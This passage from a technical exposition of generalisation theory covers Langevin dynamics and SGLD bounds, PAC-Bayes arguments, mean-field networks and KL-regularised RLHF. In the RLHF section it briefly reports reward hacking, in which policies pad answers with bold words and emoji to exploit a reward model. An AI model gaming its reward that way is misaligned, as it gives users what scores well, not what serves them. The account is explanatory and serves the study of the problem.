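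The constant C can be the larger problem. In matrix completion, the learner estimates a large matrix from some of its entries, modelling it as a product of two thin matrices. With 1,000 rows, 20 columns, a true rank of 2 and an inner dimension of 10, the model has 10,200 parameters and λ is 1,090, far below the regular value of 5,100. For 10,000 observed entries, λ·log n is about 10,000. Wang and Yang estimate that the constant is of order (inner dimension)² × (rows + columns) times a logarithm, which is 102,000 here before the logarithm is included. Unless that estimate is very loose, the constant would exceed λ·log n at any realistic sample size.

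## Training with noisy gradients

The temperature integral separates real labels from random ones, but computing it requires samples from Gibbs posteriors over network weights, which nobody can draw exactly. Gradient descent with added Gaussian noise samples from them approximately under some conditions. A guarantee for this kind of training has to cover the weights after a finite number of steps, even if their distribution has not reached the Gibbs posterior.

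### Langevin dynamics

Let θ be the vector of d network weights, and let the prior give each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Langevin dynamics with weight decay follows the equation

dθ_t = −∇L_S(θ_t) dt − θ_t/(γs²) dt + √(2/γ) dB_t,

where B_t is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of many small independent Gaussian steps. The first term moves the weights downhill on the training loss, the second (weight decay) pulls them towards zero, and the third adds noise that shrinks as γ grows.

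To find the long-run distribution, write U(θ) = L_S(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2γs²), so that the first two terms are −∇U dt. The density p of the weights then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

∂p/∂t = ∇·( p∇U + ∇p/γ ).

If p is proportional to exp(−γU), then ∇p = −γp∇U, so the bracket is zero and the density stops changing. Since exp(−γU) = exp(−γL_S)·exp(−‖θ‖²/(2s²)), this stationary density is the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature γ with the Gaussian prior.

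A computer has to take steps of some finite size η:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η·( ∇L_S(θ_k) + θ_k/(γs²) ) + √(2η/γ)·ξ_k,

where ξ_k is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. With γ = 1,000 and η = 0.01, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.0045 per step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) also replaces the full gradient with one computed on a random minibatch of examples.

Finite steps change the stationary distribution. In the Gaussian-mean example at γ = 50, steps of size 0.1 leave the mean of the output distribution correct but inflate its variance by 11%. The generalisation gap in this example depends only on the mean, so it stays at 2/101 for n = 100. No such formula is available for a network. A Metropolis correction, which accepts or rejects each step after evaluating the loss on the full training set, restores the exact Gibbs posterior but requires more computation.

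### Waiting for convergence

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) bound the excess risk of SGLD iterates in three parts. The first bounds the distance between the iterates and the Gibbs posterior, the second uses stability to bound the posterior's generalisation gap, and the third bounds how far the posterior's training loss exceeds the minimum. The third part is about d/(2γ) times a logarithm. With d = 392,500 weights and γ = 64,000, d/(2γ) alone is 3.1, already above the maximum of a loss between 0 and 1.

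Convergence can also be extremely slow. If two minima are separated by a barrier of height h in the training loss, crossing it takes time of order e^(γh). At γ = 1,000, a barrier of 0.05 gives e⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹. For a general guarantee, suppose the posterior has log-Sobolev constant α, where a larger α means faster mixing. The KL divergence between the weights' distribution and the Gibbs posterior then falls at least as fast as e^(−2αt/γ). For losses in [0,1], a standard result on bounded perturbations gives only α ≥ e^(−γ)/s², so the guaranteed convergence time is of order γs²·e^γ. Under the weaker assumptions of the 2017 paper, the constants can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

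### Following the training path

Another approach tracks how much the weights learn about the data at each step. If gradients have norm at most G, a step moves the weights by at most ηG and adds noise of variance 2η/γ to each. Such a step reveals at most ηγG²/4 nats about the sample. After k steps the mutual-information bound for losses in [0,1] gives

gap ≤ G·√( γηk / (8n) ).

With n = 10,000, γ = 1,000, η = 0.01 and G = 1, the bound is 0.11 after 100 steps and 1.1 after 10,000 steps. It grows with the square root of training time because it does not account for later noise erasing what earlier steps revealed about the training data.

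Weight decay or curvature can prevent this growth. Suppose two copies of the training use the same noise on samples that differ in one example, and every example's loss has slope at most K and curvature at least m. For small enough η, each step multiplies the distance between the copies by at most 1 − ηm, and the differing example adds at most 2ηK/n. The distance therefore never exceeds 2K/(mn), and the expected loss on any point differs by at most 2K²/(mn). This is the earlier bound for the Gibbs posterior with such losses, but it holds at every step of training.

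*Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) extends the argument to losses with several minima. It assumes that the loss is smooth and dissipative, meaning that far from the origin the gradient pulls the weights back. The noise then contracts the Wasserstein distance between two copies even where the loss is not convex. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2023) makes the same assumptions but tracks a KL divergence that bounds the mutual information between weights and data. Both bounds vanish as n grows, however long training lasts, even with a constant step size.

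The constants in these bounds limit their use. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky et al., 2025) compares four bounds that stay finite as training continues. In the table, r = 1/(γs²) is the weight-decay coefficient, g is a typical gradient norm along the path, K is a bound on the slope of the loss, and C is a bound on the loss.

| Source | Bound on the gap, up to constants |
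|---|---|
| Mou and co-authors, 2018 | g·√( γ/(rn) ) |
| Li, Luo and Qiao, 2020 | e^(4γC)·K·√(γ/r) / n |
| Futami and Fujisawa | e^(8γC)·g·√( γ/(rn) ) |
| Harel and colleagues | √( γC/n ), where C need only be the mean loss at initialisation |

With C = 0.69, the factor e^(4γC) is 16 at γ = 1 and about 10¹² at γ = 10. The first bound has no exponential factor, but it equals 10g when s = 1, γ = 1,000 and n = 10,000. The guarantee would be useful only if the gradient norm stayed below about 0.05, which can be checked only by training.

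### Divergence from a stationary law never increases

The bound of Harel and colleagues rests on a version of the second law of thermodynamics that holds for any Markov process, that is, any process whose next state depends only on its current one. Let p_t be the distribution of the weights at time t, given the sample. Run the same process from two starting distributions, p_t and the stationary distribution ρ_γ, for a further time u, and compare the joint distributions of the first and last states. The transition probabilities are identical and cancel in the density ratio, so the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is KL(p_t‖ρ_γ). Ignoring the first state cannot increase a KL divergence. The last state has distribution p_{t+u} in one run and still ρ_γ in the other, hence

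KL(p_{t+u}‖ρ_γ) ≤ KL(p_t‖ρ_γ).

The process need not converge, or even be able to reach ρ_γ.

Now start training from the prior, so that p₀ = π. Because log(ρ_γ/π) = −γL_S − log Z_γ,

KL(p_t‖π) = KL(p_t‖ρ_γ) − γE_{p_t}[L_S] − log Z_γ.

By the second law, the first term on the right is at most KL(π‖ρ_γ), which equals γE_π[L_S] + log Z_γ. The partition function cancels, leaving

KL(p_t‖π) ≤ γ·( E_π[L_S] − E_{p_t}[L_S] ) ≤ γE_π[L_S].

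The weights therefore never move further from the prior, in KL divergence, than γ times the loss at initialisation. A PAC-Bayes bound turns this into a guarantee for an error measure between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, at any time t,

average gap over p_t ≤ √( ( γ·E[L_S(θ₀)] + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

A network that outputs zero for every input has a logistic loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With n = 10,000, γ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(693/20,000) ≈ 0.19. It does not depend on the network's width, depth or training time, and the training loss can differ from the error being bounded.

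The proof optimises a parameter of the PAC-Bayes bound that must be fixed before seeing the data, but the loss at initialisation depends slightly on the sample. Using a cap on that loss or switching to the κ version of the bound avoids this problem. The κ version replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2√n/δ), which changes the result only from 0.186 to 0.187. It is also much tighter when the training error is small. At a mean training error of 0.01, it bounds the risk by about 0.10, whereas adding 0.187 to the training error gives 0.197.

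A bound for a single trained network, rather than for the average, uses the largest possible loss at initialisation instead of the mean. This raises the bound to 0.22 for losses in [0,1], and the bound can be infinite if the loss is unbounded. If the distribution of initial weights differs from the prior that the weight decay implies, KL(p₀‖π) is added to the numerator. An initial standard deviation half the prior's adds 0.32 nats per weight, or about 125,000 nats for 392,500 weights.

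The proof requires a stationary distribution that is close to the prior in both directions of the KL divergence. Suppose a process starts at a fixed hypothesis, moves to one that memorises the sample, and then stays permanently at another fixed hypothesis. Neither the start nor the end depends on the data, but the generalisation gap in between can be as large as possible. The stationary distribution has all its weight on the final hypothesis, so KL(π‖p_∞) is infinite and the proof gives no bound.

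Harel and colleagues used SGLD to train a network with four hidden layers on a two-class version of MNIST, and computed their bound at 99% confidence.

| γ | training error | test error | bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| 0.15n | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.234 |
| 0.4n | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.381 |
| n | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.603 |
| 2n | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| no noise | 0.0001 | 0.023 | above 1 |

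The guaranteed error, which is the training error plus the bound, is lowest at γ = 0.03n, where it is 0.21. The actual test error there is five times that of the network trained without noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the test error was 0.0675 both at γ = n and without noise, but the training error was 0.053 with noise and 0.025 without. The noise therefore narrowed the gap between training and test error only by making the network fit its training data less well. The theorem covers the continuous process, so applying it to SGLD with a step size of 0.01 is an approximation.

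### Training that has partly converged

The loss at initialisation is about the same for real and random labels, so the second-law bound cannot distinguish them. Maurer and colleagues recover the distinction by keeping track of how far training has progressed. Let c_t be the fraction KL(p_t‖ρ_γ)/KL(π‖ρ_γ) of the original divergence that remains. The steps above then give

KL(p_t‖π) ≤ c_t·γE_π[L_S] + (1 − c_t)·∫₀^γ m(u) du,

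where m(u) is again the mean training loss of the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature u. In the earlier example with n = γ = 1,000, the area under the loss curve was 160 for real labels and 426 for random ones, and γ times the initial loss is 500. With no training errors, the risk bound for real labels is 0.40 at c_t = 1, 0.29 at c_t = ½ and 0.15 at full convergence. In practice, though, nobody knows c_t.

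A schedule that raises γ in stages avoids this problem. While γ is fixed, KL(p‖π) + γE_p[L_S] cannot increase, because it differs from KL(p‖ρ_γ) only by a constant. Raising γ from γ_{k−1} to γ_k adds (γ_k − γ_{k−1})·E_p[L_S]. Starting from the prior at γ = 0 and adding up the increases,

KL(p‖π) ≤ Σ_k (γ_k − γ_{k−1})·E_{p_{k−1}}[L_S] − γE_p[L_S],

where p_{k−1} is the distribution of the weights when γ is raised to γ_k. This is the staircase sum from the previous section with the losses of the actual training run in place of Gibbs averages, and it holds even if no stage reaches equilibrium. Slow mixing keeps the measured losses high, which makes the bound larger but not wrong. The averages are over repeated runs on the same sample, and the stationary law must be exactly Gibbs at each stage, as it is for the continuous process and for Metropolis-corrected steps. Ordinary noisy gradient steps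 do not satisfy this condition.

### Experiments with real and random labels

Maurer and colleagues tested how well the temperature integral predicts the test error of real networks. Most of their experiments used 2,000 to 8,000 images and two classes, either the MNIST digits 0–4 against 5–9 or animals against vehicles from CIFAR-10. They trained with noisy gradients at γ = 0, 500, 1,000 and successive doublings up to 64,000, once with the true labels and once with random ones. At each γ they trained until a slow running average of the loss stopped falling, and they estimated m(γ) with a second running average.

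With true MNIST labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at γ = 500 and to 0.1 at γ = 1,000, whereas with random labels it reached about 0.1 only at γ = 64,000.

Turning these curves into rigorous bounds would require a limit on the error from finite steps. The available convergence theorem bounds the divergence between the long-run distribution and the Gibbs posterior by about 8ηdγR²/α, where R limits the curvature of the loss. The posteriors at γ and 2γ differ by at most γ·m(γ) nats, so we can tell them apart only if the error is smaller than this. Even with R = α = 1, the smallest network, with 392,500 weights, would need a step size of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the experiments used 0.005 and 0.01. With the smaller step size and γ = 64,000, reducing the initial error by a factor of e would take about 2 × 10¹¹ steps.

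The reported bounds therefore use a calibration. A is the estimated KL divergence for the true labels, and Ā is the estimate for random labels. No classifier can beat an error of 1/2 on random two-class labels, so Maurer and colleagues find the smallest factor r for which a divergence of rĀ gives a bound of at least 1/2 at every γ. They then use rA for the true labels. This is valid only if the PAC-Bayes bound is nearly tight for random labels and the true divergences for the two sets of labels have the same ratio as A and Ā. The first assumption is plausible, since the bound for the lookup table was within 0.01 of the true risk.

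They justify the assumed ratio only for linear regression as γ → ∞. In that limit, the part of the divergence that depends on the labels stays constant while the rest grows like log γ, so both ratios tend to 1. But the method is useful when A is much smaller than Ā, and there the support for the assumption is that the calibrated bounds exceeded the test error in every case they tried.

The table shows results for 8,000 training images at γ = 64,000, together with the test error of the same networks trained by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

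| Data and network | test error, SGD | test error, SGLD | calibrated bound, SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.131 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.142 | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.281 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.203 |

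The bounds rank the three networks correctly on each dataset, and so do the bounds computed at γ = 1,000. But much of their tightness comes from calibration. The calibration factor r was 0.77 for the two-layer MNIST network and stable across random seeds, but it was 0.08 for LeNet-5, so calibration divided the estimated divergence by about 12. If LeNet-5 made almost no training errors, its bound without calibration would be about 0.37 instead of 0.038. The bounds for random labels stay above 1/2 by construction, so they are not independent evidence for the method.

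On the full ten-class MNIST task, Maurer and colleagues compare their results with those of Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, who trained Gaussian distributions over weights in 2021. Three of the four objectives they trained with come from PAC-Bayes bounds, and the fourth, Bayes by Backprop, is a standard method for Bayesian neural networks. All four use a prior that does not depend on the data.

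| Method | dense network: test error | bound | convolutional network: test error | bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic objective | 0.092 | 0.316 | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Lambda objective | 0.073 | 0.328 | 0.040 | 0.220 |
| Classic objective | 0.141 | 0.330 | 0.087 | 0.228 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.029 | 0.552 | 0.015 | 0.365 |
| SGLD, calibrated | 0.034 | 0.247 | 0.018 | 0.203 |

The SGLD networks have the lowest bounds and a test error close to the best in the table. But only the first four rows contain certificates, which hold with a stated probability because one can compute the KL divergence between two Gaussians exactly. The last row does not contain a certificate because of the calibration.

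### Two-layer networks and the Poincaré inequality

For one class of networks, theory does cover noisy gradient steps of finite size. Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size*, study networks with one hidden layer of smooth, bounded units, such as tanh, and fixed output weights. They use the Poincaré inequality, which holds with constant c if, for every smooth function h of the weights,

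Var(h) ≤ c·E[ ‖∇h‖² ]

under the Gibbs posterior. The inequality holds for these networks once the weight decay exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the inputs and output weights but not on the number of hidden units.

The Poincaré inequality leads to a stability bound. When two training sets differ in one example, the density ratio of their posteriors has a factor γ/n in its exponent, so its gradient carries the same factor. The inequality bounds the variance of the ratio in terms of that gradient, and a small variance means that the two posteriors are close in Wasserstein distance. Changing one example therefore changes the expected loss on any point by at most a constant times γc/n, where c is the Poincaré constant. In the Gaussian-mean example, c is the posterior variance 1/(1 + 2γ), so γc stays below ½ at every temperature. With several separated minima, c can grow exponentially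 with γ.

Kumar and colleagues do not determine the size of c, and generic upper bounds on it grow exponentially with the number of weights. The rest of the constant also depends on the width, although the weight-decay threshold does not. Under their estimates of the smoothness of the loss, this part grows at most as the fifth power of the number of hidden units.

The exact Gibbs posterior does not need this argument, because with bounded units and labels the loss without weight decay lies between 0 and some M, and the earlier stability bound then limits the gap to γM²/(2n), which does not depend on c. The Poincaré inequality matters more for the iterates, because it guarantees that noisy gradient descent with a small enough fixed step comes as close as desired to the Gibbs posterior, for any width and any training data. The number of steps needed grows with c² and with the cube of the number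 of weights.

The weight decay seems to reduce accuracy. On a two-class MNIST task, with weight decay set by the threshold, the networks reached a test accuracy of only 72–73%. Kumar and colleagues obtained similar results with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, at the same weight decay, so the noise is probably not the cause of the low accuracy.

### Plain stochastic gradient descent

Most networks are trained without added noise, so after initialisation the only randomness comes from the choice of minibatches. If per-example gradients had the same variance v in every direction, a step of size η with batches of b examples would match Langevin dynamics at γ = 2b/(ηv). For b = 100, η = 0.01 and v = 1, γ is 20,000. But minibatch noise lies within the span of the n per-example gradients, so a network with far more weights than examples receives no noise in most directions. The noise also depends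 on the current weights, and it is zero where every example's gradient is zero. The distribution of the weights may then concentrate on a lower-dimensional surface, which would make its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior infinite.

The second-law argument would apply to SGD with a constant step size if someone could write down its stationary distribution and compare it with the prior. Harel and colleagues note that this is possible only in simple cases, such as quadratic losses. They cite Azizian and co-authors, who show that the long-run distribution of SGD resembles a Gibbs posterior but also depends on the step size and the shape of the loss surface.

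One can also treat SGD as the limit of SGLD as γ → ∞. In all six comparisons above, the test error of SGD was below the calibrated bound for SGLD, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that low-temperature bounds may transfer to SGD. No theorem yet supports this, and the second-law bound becomes vacuous as γ → ∞.

Without weight decay or a limit on the size of the weights, Langevin dynamics may have no stationary probability distribution. A flexible enough network would then probably fit random labels eventually, so a useful guarantee would have to depend on the training time.

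## Wide neural networks with a KL penalty

In the guarantees so far, the KL penalty applied to a distribution over complete predictors. A very wide network can also be viewed as a distribution over its hidden units, with the penalty applied to that distribution. This leads to bounds that do not grow with the number of units.

### A network as a distribution over neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer of r units. Unit i has input weights wᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, written together as θᵢ, and it contributes φ(θᵢ, x) = aᵢ·s(wᵢ·x), where s is the activation function. The output is the average contribution,

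f_m(x) = (1/r) · Σᵢ φ(θᵢ, x) = E_{θ∼m}[ φ(θ, x) ],

where m is the distribution that puts weight 1/r on each θᵢ. Swapping two units leaves the output unchanged, so only m matters. As r grows, m can approach a continuous distribution, and researchers call this limit the mean-field network.

The loss on an example z = (x, y) is ℓ(m, z) = ℓ₀(f_m(x), y), such as (f_m(x) − y)². For a Gibbs posterior over predictors, the learner averages the losses of many predictors, so the expected loss is linear in the distribution. Here the learner applies the loss to an average, so the loss is non-linear in m. The prediction is linear in m, so the loss is still convex in m if ℓ₀ is convex in the prediction, even though it is usually not convex in the weights.

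Let R(m, S) be the average of ℓ(m, Zᵢ) over the sample, and let π be a prior for a single neuron. Training minimises

R(m, S) + KL(m‖π)/γ.

### A Gibbs measure that depends on itself

Finding the minimiser requires a derivative with respect to a distribution. Replace m by a mixture with weight 1 − ε on m and weight ε on a neuron θ. The derivative δU/δm(m, θ) is the rate at which U(m) changes as ε increases from zero. For the network,

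δℓ/δm(m, z, θ) = ℓ₀′(f_m(x), y) · ( φ(θ, x) − f_m(x) ),

where ℓ₀′ is the slope of the loss in the prediction. Suppose that the network predicts 2, the label is 5 and the loss is squared error. The slope is −6, so a neuron that contributes 4 has derivative −12, and more neurons like it would lower the loss.

At the minimum, shifting probability from one neuron to another cannot help, so the derivative of the whole objective is the same for every θ. Rearranging this condition gives

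m_S(θ) ∝ π(θ) · exp( −γ·V_S(θ) ), with V_S(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ δℓ/δm(m_S, Zᵢ, θ).

This has the Gibbs form, but the energy V_S depends on m_S, so the equation defines m_S only as a fixed point. In *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors* (2023), Aminian and colleagues use the convexity of the risk and the strict convexity of the KL divergence to prove that the equation has exactly one solution.

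We can solve a mean-field version of the Gaussian-mean example by hand. Let each neuron be a real number θ with a standard Gaussian prior, let the network output the average f of its neurons, and let the loss be (f − z)². The energy is 2(f − Z̄)(θ − f), where Z̄ is the sample average. Because the energy is linear in θ, it shifts the Gaussian's mean to 2γ(Z̄ − f) and leaves its variance at 1. This mean must equal f, so f = 2γZ̄/(1 + 2γ).

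The earlier Gibbs posterior over single predictors had the same mean, so the expected gap is also 2/101 ≈ 0.0198 for n = 100 and γ = 50. That posterior narrowed to variance 1/101, whereas the neurons keep variance 1 because the loss depends only on their average.

### Why the exact formula fails

If one neuron W is drawn from m_S in this example, the mutual information and lautum information between W and the sample sum to 0.0098, the variance of the shifting mean. Dividing this sum by γ gives 0.000196, which is 1/101 of the gap.

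The proof of the exact formula relied on the training loss being the exponent of the Gibbs density. Here the exponent is the derivative of the risk at m_S, and its average over independent samples is not the population risk. Convexity still gives an inequality. Let m̄ be the average of m_S over samples. Since a convex function lies above its tangents,

(I + Lau)/γ = E_S E_{θ∼m̄}[ V_S(θ) ] ≤ E_S[ R(m̄, S) − R(m_S, S) ] ≤ gap.

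The last step holds because m̄ is independent of any particular sample and its population risk is at most the average population risk of the m_S. The gap is therefore still non-negative, but the information about a single neuron gives only a lower bound.

For a network of finite width, the exact formula does hold for the joint distribution of all the weights, but at a different inverse temperature. The KL divergences of r independent neurons add up, so a penalty KL(m‖π)/γ on one neuron's distribution corresponds to a Gibbs posterior over all the weights at inverse temperature rγ. For losses between 0 and 1, the earlier worst-case bound becomes rγ/(2n), which equals 5 with 1,000 neurons, γ = 100 and n = 10,000. In the Gaussian example, however, the gap is the same at every width, so the bound grows with r even though the gap does not.

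### The covariance argument with feedback

Aminian, Cohen and Szpruch avoid this growth by working with m directly. As in the stability analysis, the expected gap is the average drop in loss on a fresh example Z′ when Z′ replaces Zᵢ, which turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾. For each mixture of m_S and m_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}, let f(θ) be the derivative of ℓ(·, Z′) with respect to m at that mixture. The drop is the average of f under m_S minus its average under m_{S⁽ⁱ⁾}, averaged over the mixtures.

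Now move weight gradually from Zᵢ to Z′, and let m_t be the minimiser when Zᵢ has weight 1 − t and Z′ has weight t. Its energy V_t changes at some rate V̇_t, and the covariance rule from the linear case gives

d/dt E_{m_t}[f] = −γ·Cov_{m_t}( f, V̇_t ).

In the linear case V̇_t was just the difference between the two losses, divided by n. Here m_t moves as well, and this changes the energy of every neuron. The rate therefore satisfies an equation of its own:

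V̇_t(θ) = g(θ)/n − γ·Cov_{θ′∼m_t}( K(θ, θ′), V̇_t(θ′) ).

The function g is the derivative of the loss on Z′ minus the derivative of the loss on Zᵢ, both at m_t. The kernel K is the second derivative of the risk. For the network, K(θ, θ′) is the average over the examples of ℓ₀″ · (φ(θ, x) − f_m(x)) · (φ(θ′, x) − f_m(x)), where ℓ₀″ is the curvature of the loss.

Write C for the operator that takes a function h to the covariance of K(θ, ·) with h. Solving the equation gives

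V̇_t = (1 + γC)⁻¹ g/n.

The loss is convex in m, so the eigenvalues of C are non-negative. The inverse divides each component of g by 1 + γ·(its eigenvalue), which is at least 1. Intuitively, as the neurons move to fit Z′, the error on Z′ shrinks, which weakens the pull on the neurons.

The proof then drops the feedback, which can only make the bound larger, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the covariance. The result is γ/n times the root-mean-square sizes of f and g over the neurons. Bounding these sizes by moments gives the theorem,

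|gap| ≤ c · (γ/n) · E[ (1 + ‖Z‖²)⁴ ].

Dropping the feedback can make the calculated gap far too large. In the Gaussian example, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 2, so the feedback divides the response by 1 + 2γ = 101. Without it, the calculated gap would be 2 instead of 0.0198.

### How strong the assumptions are

| Assumption | Allows | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| loss convex in the prediction, at most quadratic growth, bounded second derivative | squared loss, logistic loss | 0–1 loss, absolute error |
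| activation grows at most linearly | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, step function | quadratic activations |
| prior density falls faster than exp(−‖θ‖⁸) | density proportional to exp(−‖θ‖¹⁰) | Gaussian priors, and so ordinary weight decay |
| data have finite eighth moments | images, Gaussian data | data with very heavy tails |
| exact minimiser over all distributions m | the infinite-width limit | any network that people actually train |

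The conditions on the loss, activation and data are mild, but the condition on the prior is strong because nearly all practical weight decay is quadratic. This last condition arises because a neuron's output can grow like ‖θ‖², the derivative of a squared loss like ‖θ‖⁴, and the variance of that derivative like ‖θ‖⁸.

For neural networks, the theorem establishes only that the constant c exists, and Aminian and colleagues do not calculate it. The general formula for c relies on a bound on the moments of the neurons that does not depend on γ, but the proof of that bound seems to contain an error. E[‖θ‖^p] enters the objective through the KL penalty, so it should have weight 1/γ, but the proof gives it weight 1. With the correct weight, the moment bound can grow in proportion to γ, and c can grow with the square of the moment bound. The 1/n rate still holds at fixed γ, but the argument no longer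 shows that the generalisation bound is proportional to γ.

This problem disappears under the extra assumption that one fixed distribution m* has zero loss on every example and a finite KL divergence from the prior. The KL divergence of m_S from the prior is then at most that of m*, since otherwise m* would have a lower objective. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, this bound on the KL divergence also bounds the moments at every γ.

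For bounded neurons there is a simpler route with an explicit constant. The earlier stability argument from the strong convexity of the KL divergence still works when the loss is convex in m, instead of linear. If |φ(θ, x)| ≤ B for every neuron that the prior allows, and the loss has slope at most K in the prediction, replacing one example moves m_S by at most 2KBγ/n in L1 distance. The gap is then at most

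2K²B²γ/n.

With K = B = 1, γ = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 at infinite width. It holds for any prior, including a Gaussian, and for data distributions with any tail behaviour. Tanh units with output weights limited to [−1, 1] satisfy the condition with B = 1, but units with Gaussian output weights do not.

### Population risk and the earlier bounds

Earlier work on mean-field networks had obtained bounds of order 1/√n. Nitanda and co-authors (2021) and Nishikawa and co-authors (2022) assume that some distribution m* fits the training data perfectly. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

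(c′/√n) · ( √KL(m*‖π) + √log(1/δ) )

for some constant c′. Their proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random signs.

At fixed γ, the γ/n bound falls faster with n than the 1/√n bound, but it covers only the expected gap. The 1/√n bound holds with high probability. It does not depend on γ, so it is smaller once γ is well above √n. Aminian and colleagues also bound the mean squared gap by a quantity of order γ/n, if the data have finite sixteenth moments. Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a high-probability bound, but that bound grows like 1/√δ.

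The earlier risk argument for Gibbs posteriors over predictors carries over. If m* fits perfectly and A is the constant in front of γ/n in the gap bound,

E[ population risk ] ≤ KL(m*‖π)/γ + Aγ/n.

The right side is smallest at γ = √(n·KL(m*‖π)/A), which is of order √n, and there it equals 2√(A·KL(m*‖π)/n). For absolute error with K = B = 1, the explicit bound gives A = 2. If KL(m*‖π) = 10 and n = 10,000, the best γ is about 224 and the risk is at most about 0.089. The explicit bound also holds when m* does not fit perfectly, with the population risk of m* as an extra term on the right.

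These results concern the minimiser for an infinitely wide network. Noisy gradient descent approximates this minimiser when each neuron follows Langevin dynamics with an energy that depends on all the other neurons. Hu and co-authors (2020) proved that these dynamics converge exponentially fast in continuous time if the KL penalty is strong enough. A guarantee for a real network would also have to include the errors from finite width, finite step size and finite training time.

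### Extensions

Aminian, Szpruch and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding Transfer Learning via Mean-field Analysis*, apply the method to a learner with n_t examples from the target task and n_s from a related source task. One approach trains on a weighted average of the two training losses, with weight α on the target loss. The gap on the target task is then of order αγ/n_t. With α = n_t/(n_t + n_s), this equals γ/(n_t + n_s), as if all the examples came from the target task. For 1,000 target examples and 9,000 source examples, the gap bound is a tenth of what the target data alone would give. But the bound on the excess risk also includes a distance between the two data distributions, multiplied by 1 − α (0.9 in this example), and more source data cannot remove that term. The excess risk bound therefore falls like 1/√(n_t + n_s) only if the tasks are nearly the same.

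In the other approach, fine-tuning, the learner trains on the source task, freezes the distribution of some parameters, and retrains the rest on the target task. The bound on its generalisation gap is of order γ/n_t, so the source data do not reduce the bound.

*Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments* (Baros, Cohen and Reisinger, 2025) studies decisions over time, such as choosing an aircraft's velocity in uncertain wind. The data are n independent recordings of an environment that the controller cannot influence, and the dynamics and costs are known. Without a penalty, a flexible controller learns to anticipate the recordings. For example, an investor who trains on one recorded price path learns which early price move came before a rise and bets everything whenever that move occurs, although the price may fall the next time.

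The method trains a separate wide network for each time step, starting from the last, with a KL penalty on each network. The gap between the expected cost on new recordings and the average cost on the training recordings is again of order γ/n at fixed γ. The moment bound in the proof omits the same factor, so the dependence on γ is unresolved here too. The assumptions become more demanding as the number of time steps T grows, since the data may need finite moments up to order 4T + 14, which is 54 for ten steps.

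The cost must also be convex in the distribution over neurons at each step, which Baros and colleagues call "somewhat restrictive". Linear dynamics with convex costs satisfy this condition, but a small gap still does not imply a good controller. Each network trains on states that a fixed reference controller reaches. If that controller always arrives at the same state, the network learns nothing about the others, and its poor choices affect the training of the networks for earlier steps. The final controller may then perform equally badly on old and new recordings.

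*Generalization Error of Graph Neural Networks in the Mean-field Regime* (2024) extends the bound for the KL-penalised minimiser to graph neural networks with one hidden layer. The theory for deep networks is less complete. *Genericity of Polyak-Lojasiewicz Inequalities for Entropic Mean-Field Neural ODEs* (2025) studies networks whose layers form a continuous flow, trained with an entropy penalty. It does not address generalisation bounds, and it leaves open whether its local stability results carry over to networks of large but finite depth and width.

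## KL penalties in language-model policy training

When developers fine-tune a language model, the KL penalty usually applies to the distribution over the model's own responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model. A policy π assigns each prompt x a distribution over responses a, and the starting model is the reference policy π₀. Training maximises the penalised reward

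E[ r(x, a) ] − E_x[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ] / η.

Without the KL penalty, the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions policies that fill their answers with bold words and emoji to raise their reward.

By the variational argument of the first section, with reward in place of negative loss, the optimal policy is a Gibbs distribution,

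π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp( η·r*(x, a) ) / Z(x),

where r* is the true reward.

The policy π* is a distribution over responses, not over hypotheses, and η multiplies the reward of one response instead of an average over n training examples. The data enter only through the reward model, which the learner fits to n comparisons or scores. The theory also bounds the shortfall, which is the penalised reward of π* minus that of the learned policy, instead of the train–test gap. For example, a learner that returns the reference policy unchanged has no train–test gap but can have a large shortfall.

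### Why the shortfall falls like 1/n

By the same variational argument, any policy π has

shortfall = E_x[ KL(π‖π*) ] / η.

Suppose the learner has an estimated reward r̂ and uses the policy π̂ that is optimal for it. Let Δ = r̂ − r* be the reward error, and let π_t be the Gibbs policy for the reward r* + tΔ, so that t = 0 gives π* and t = 1 gives π̂. The log-ratio of π̂ to π* is ηΔ minus a constant, and for a single prompt

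KL(π̂‖π*)/η = ∫₀¹ ( E_{π̂}[Δ] − E_{π_t}[Δ] ) dt.

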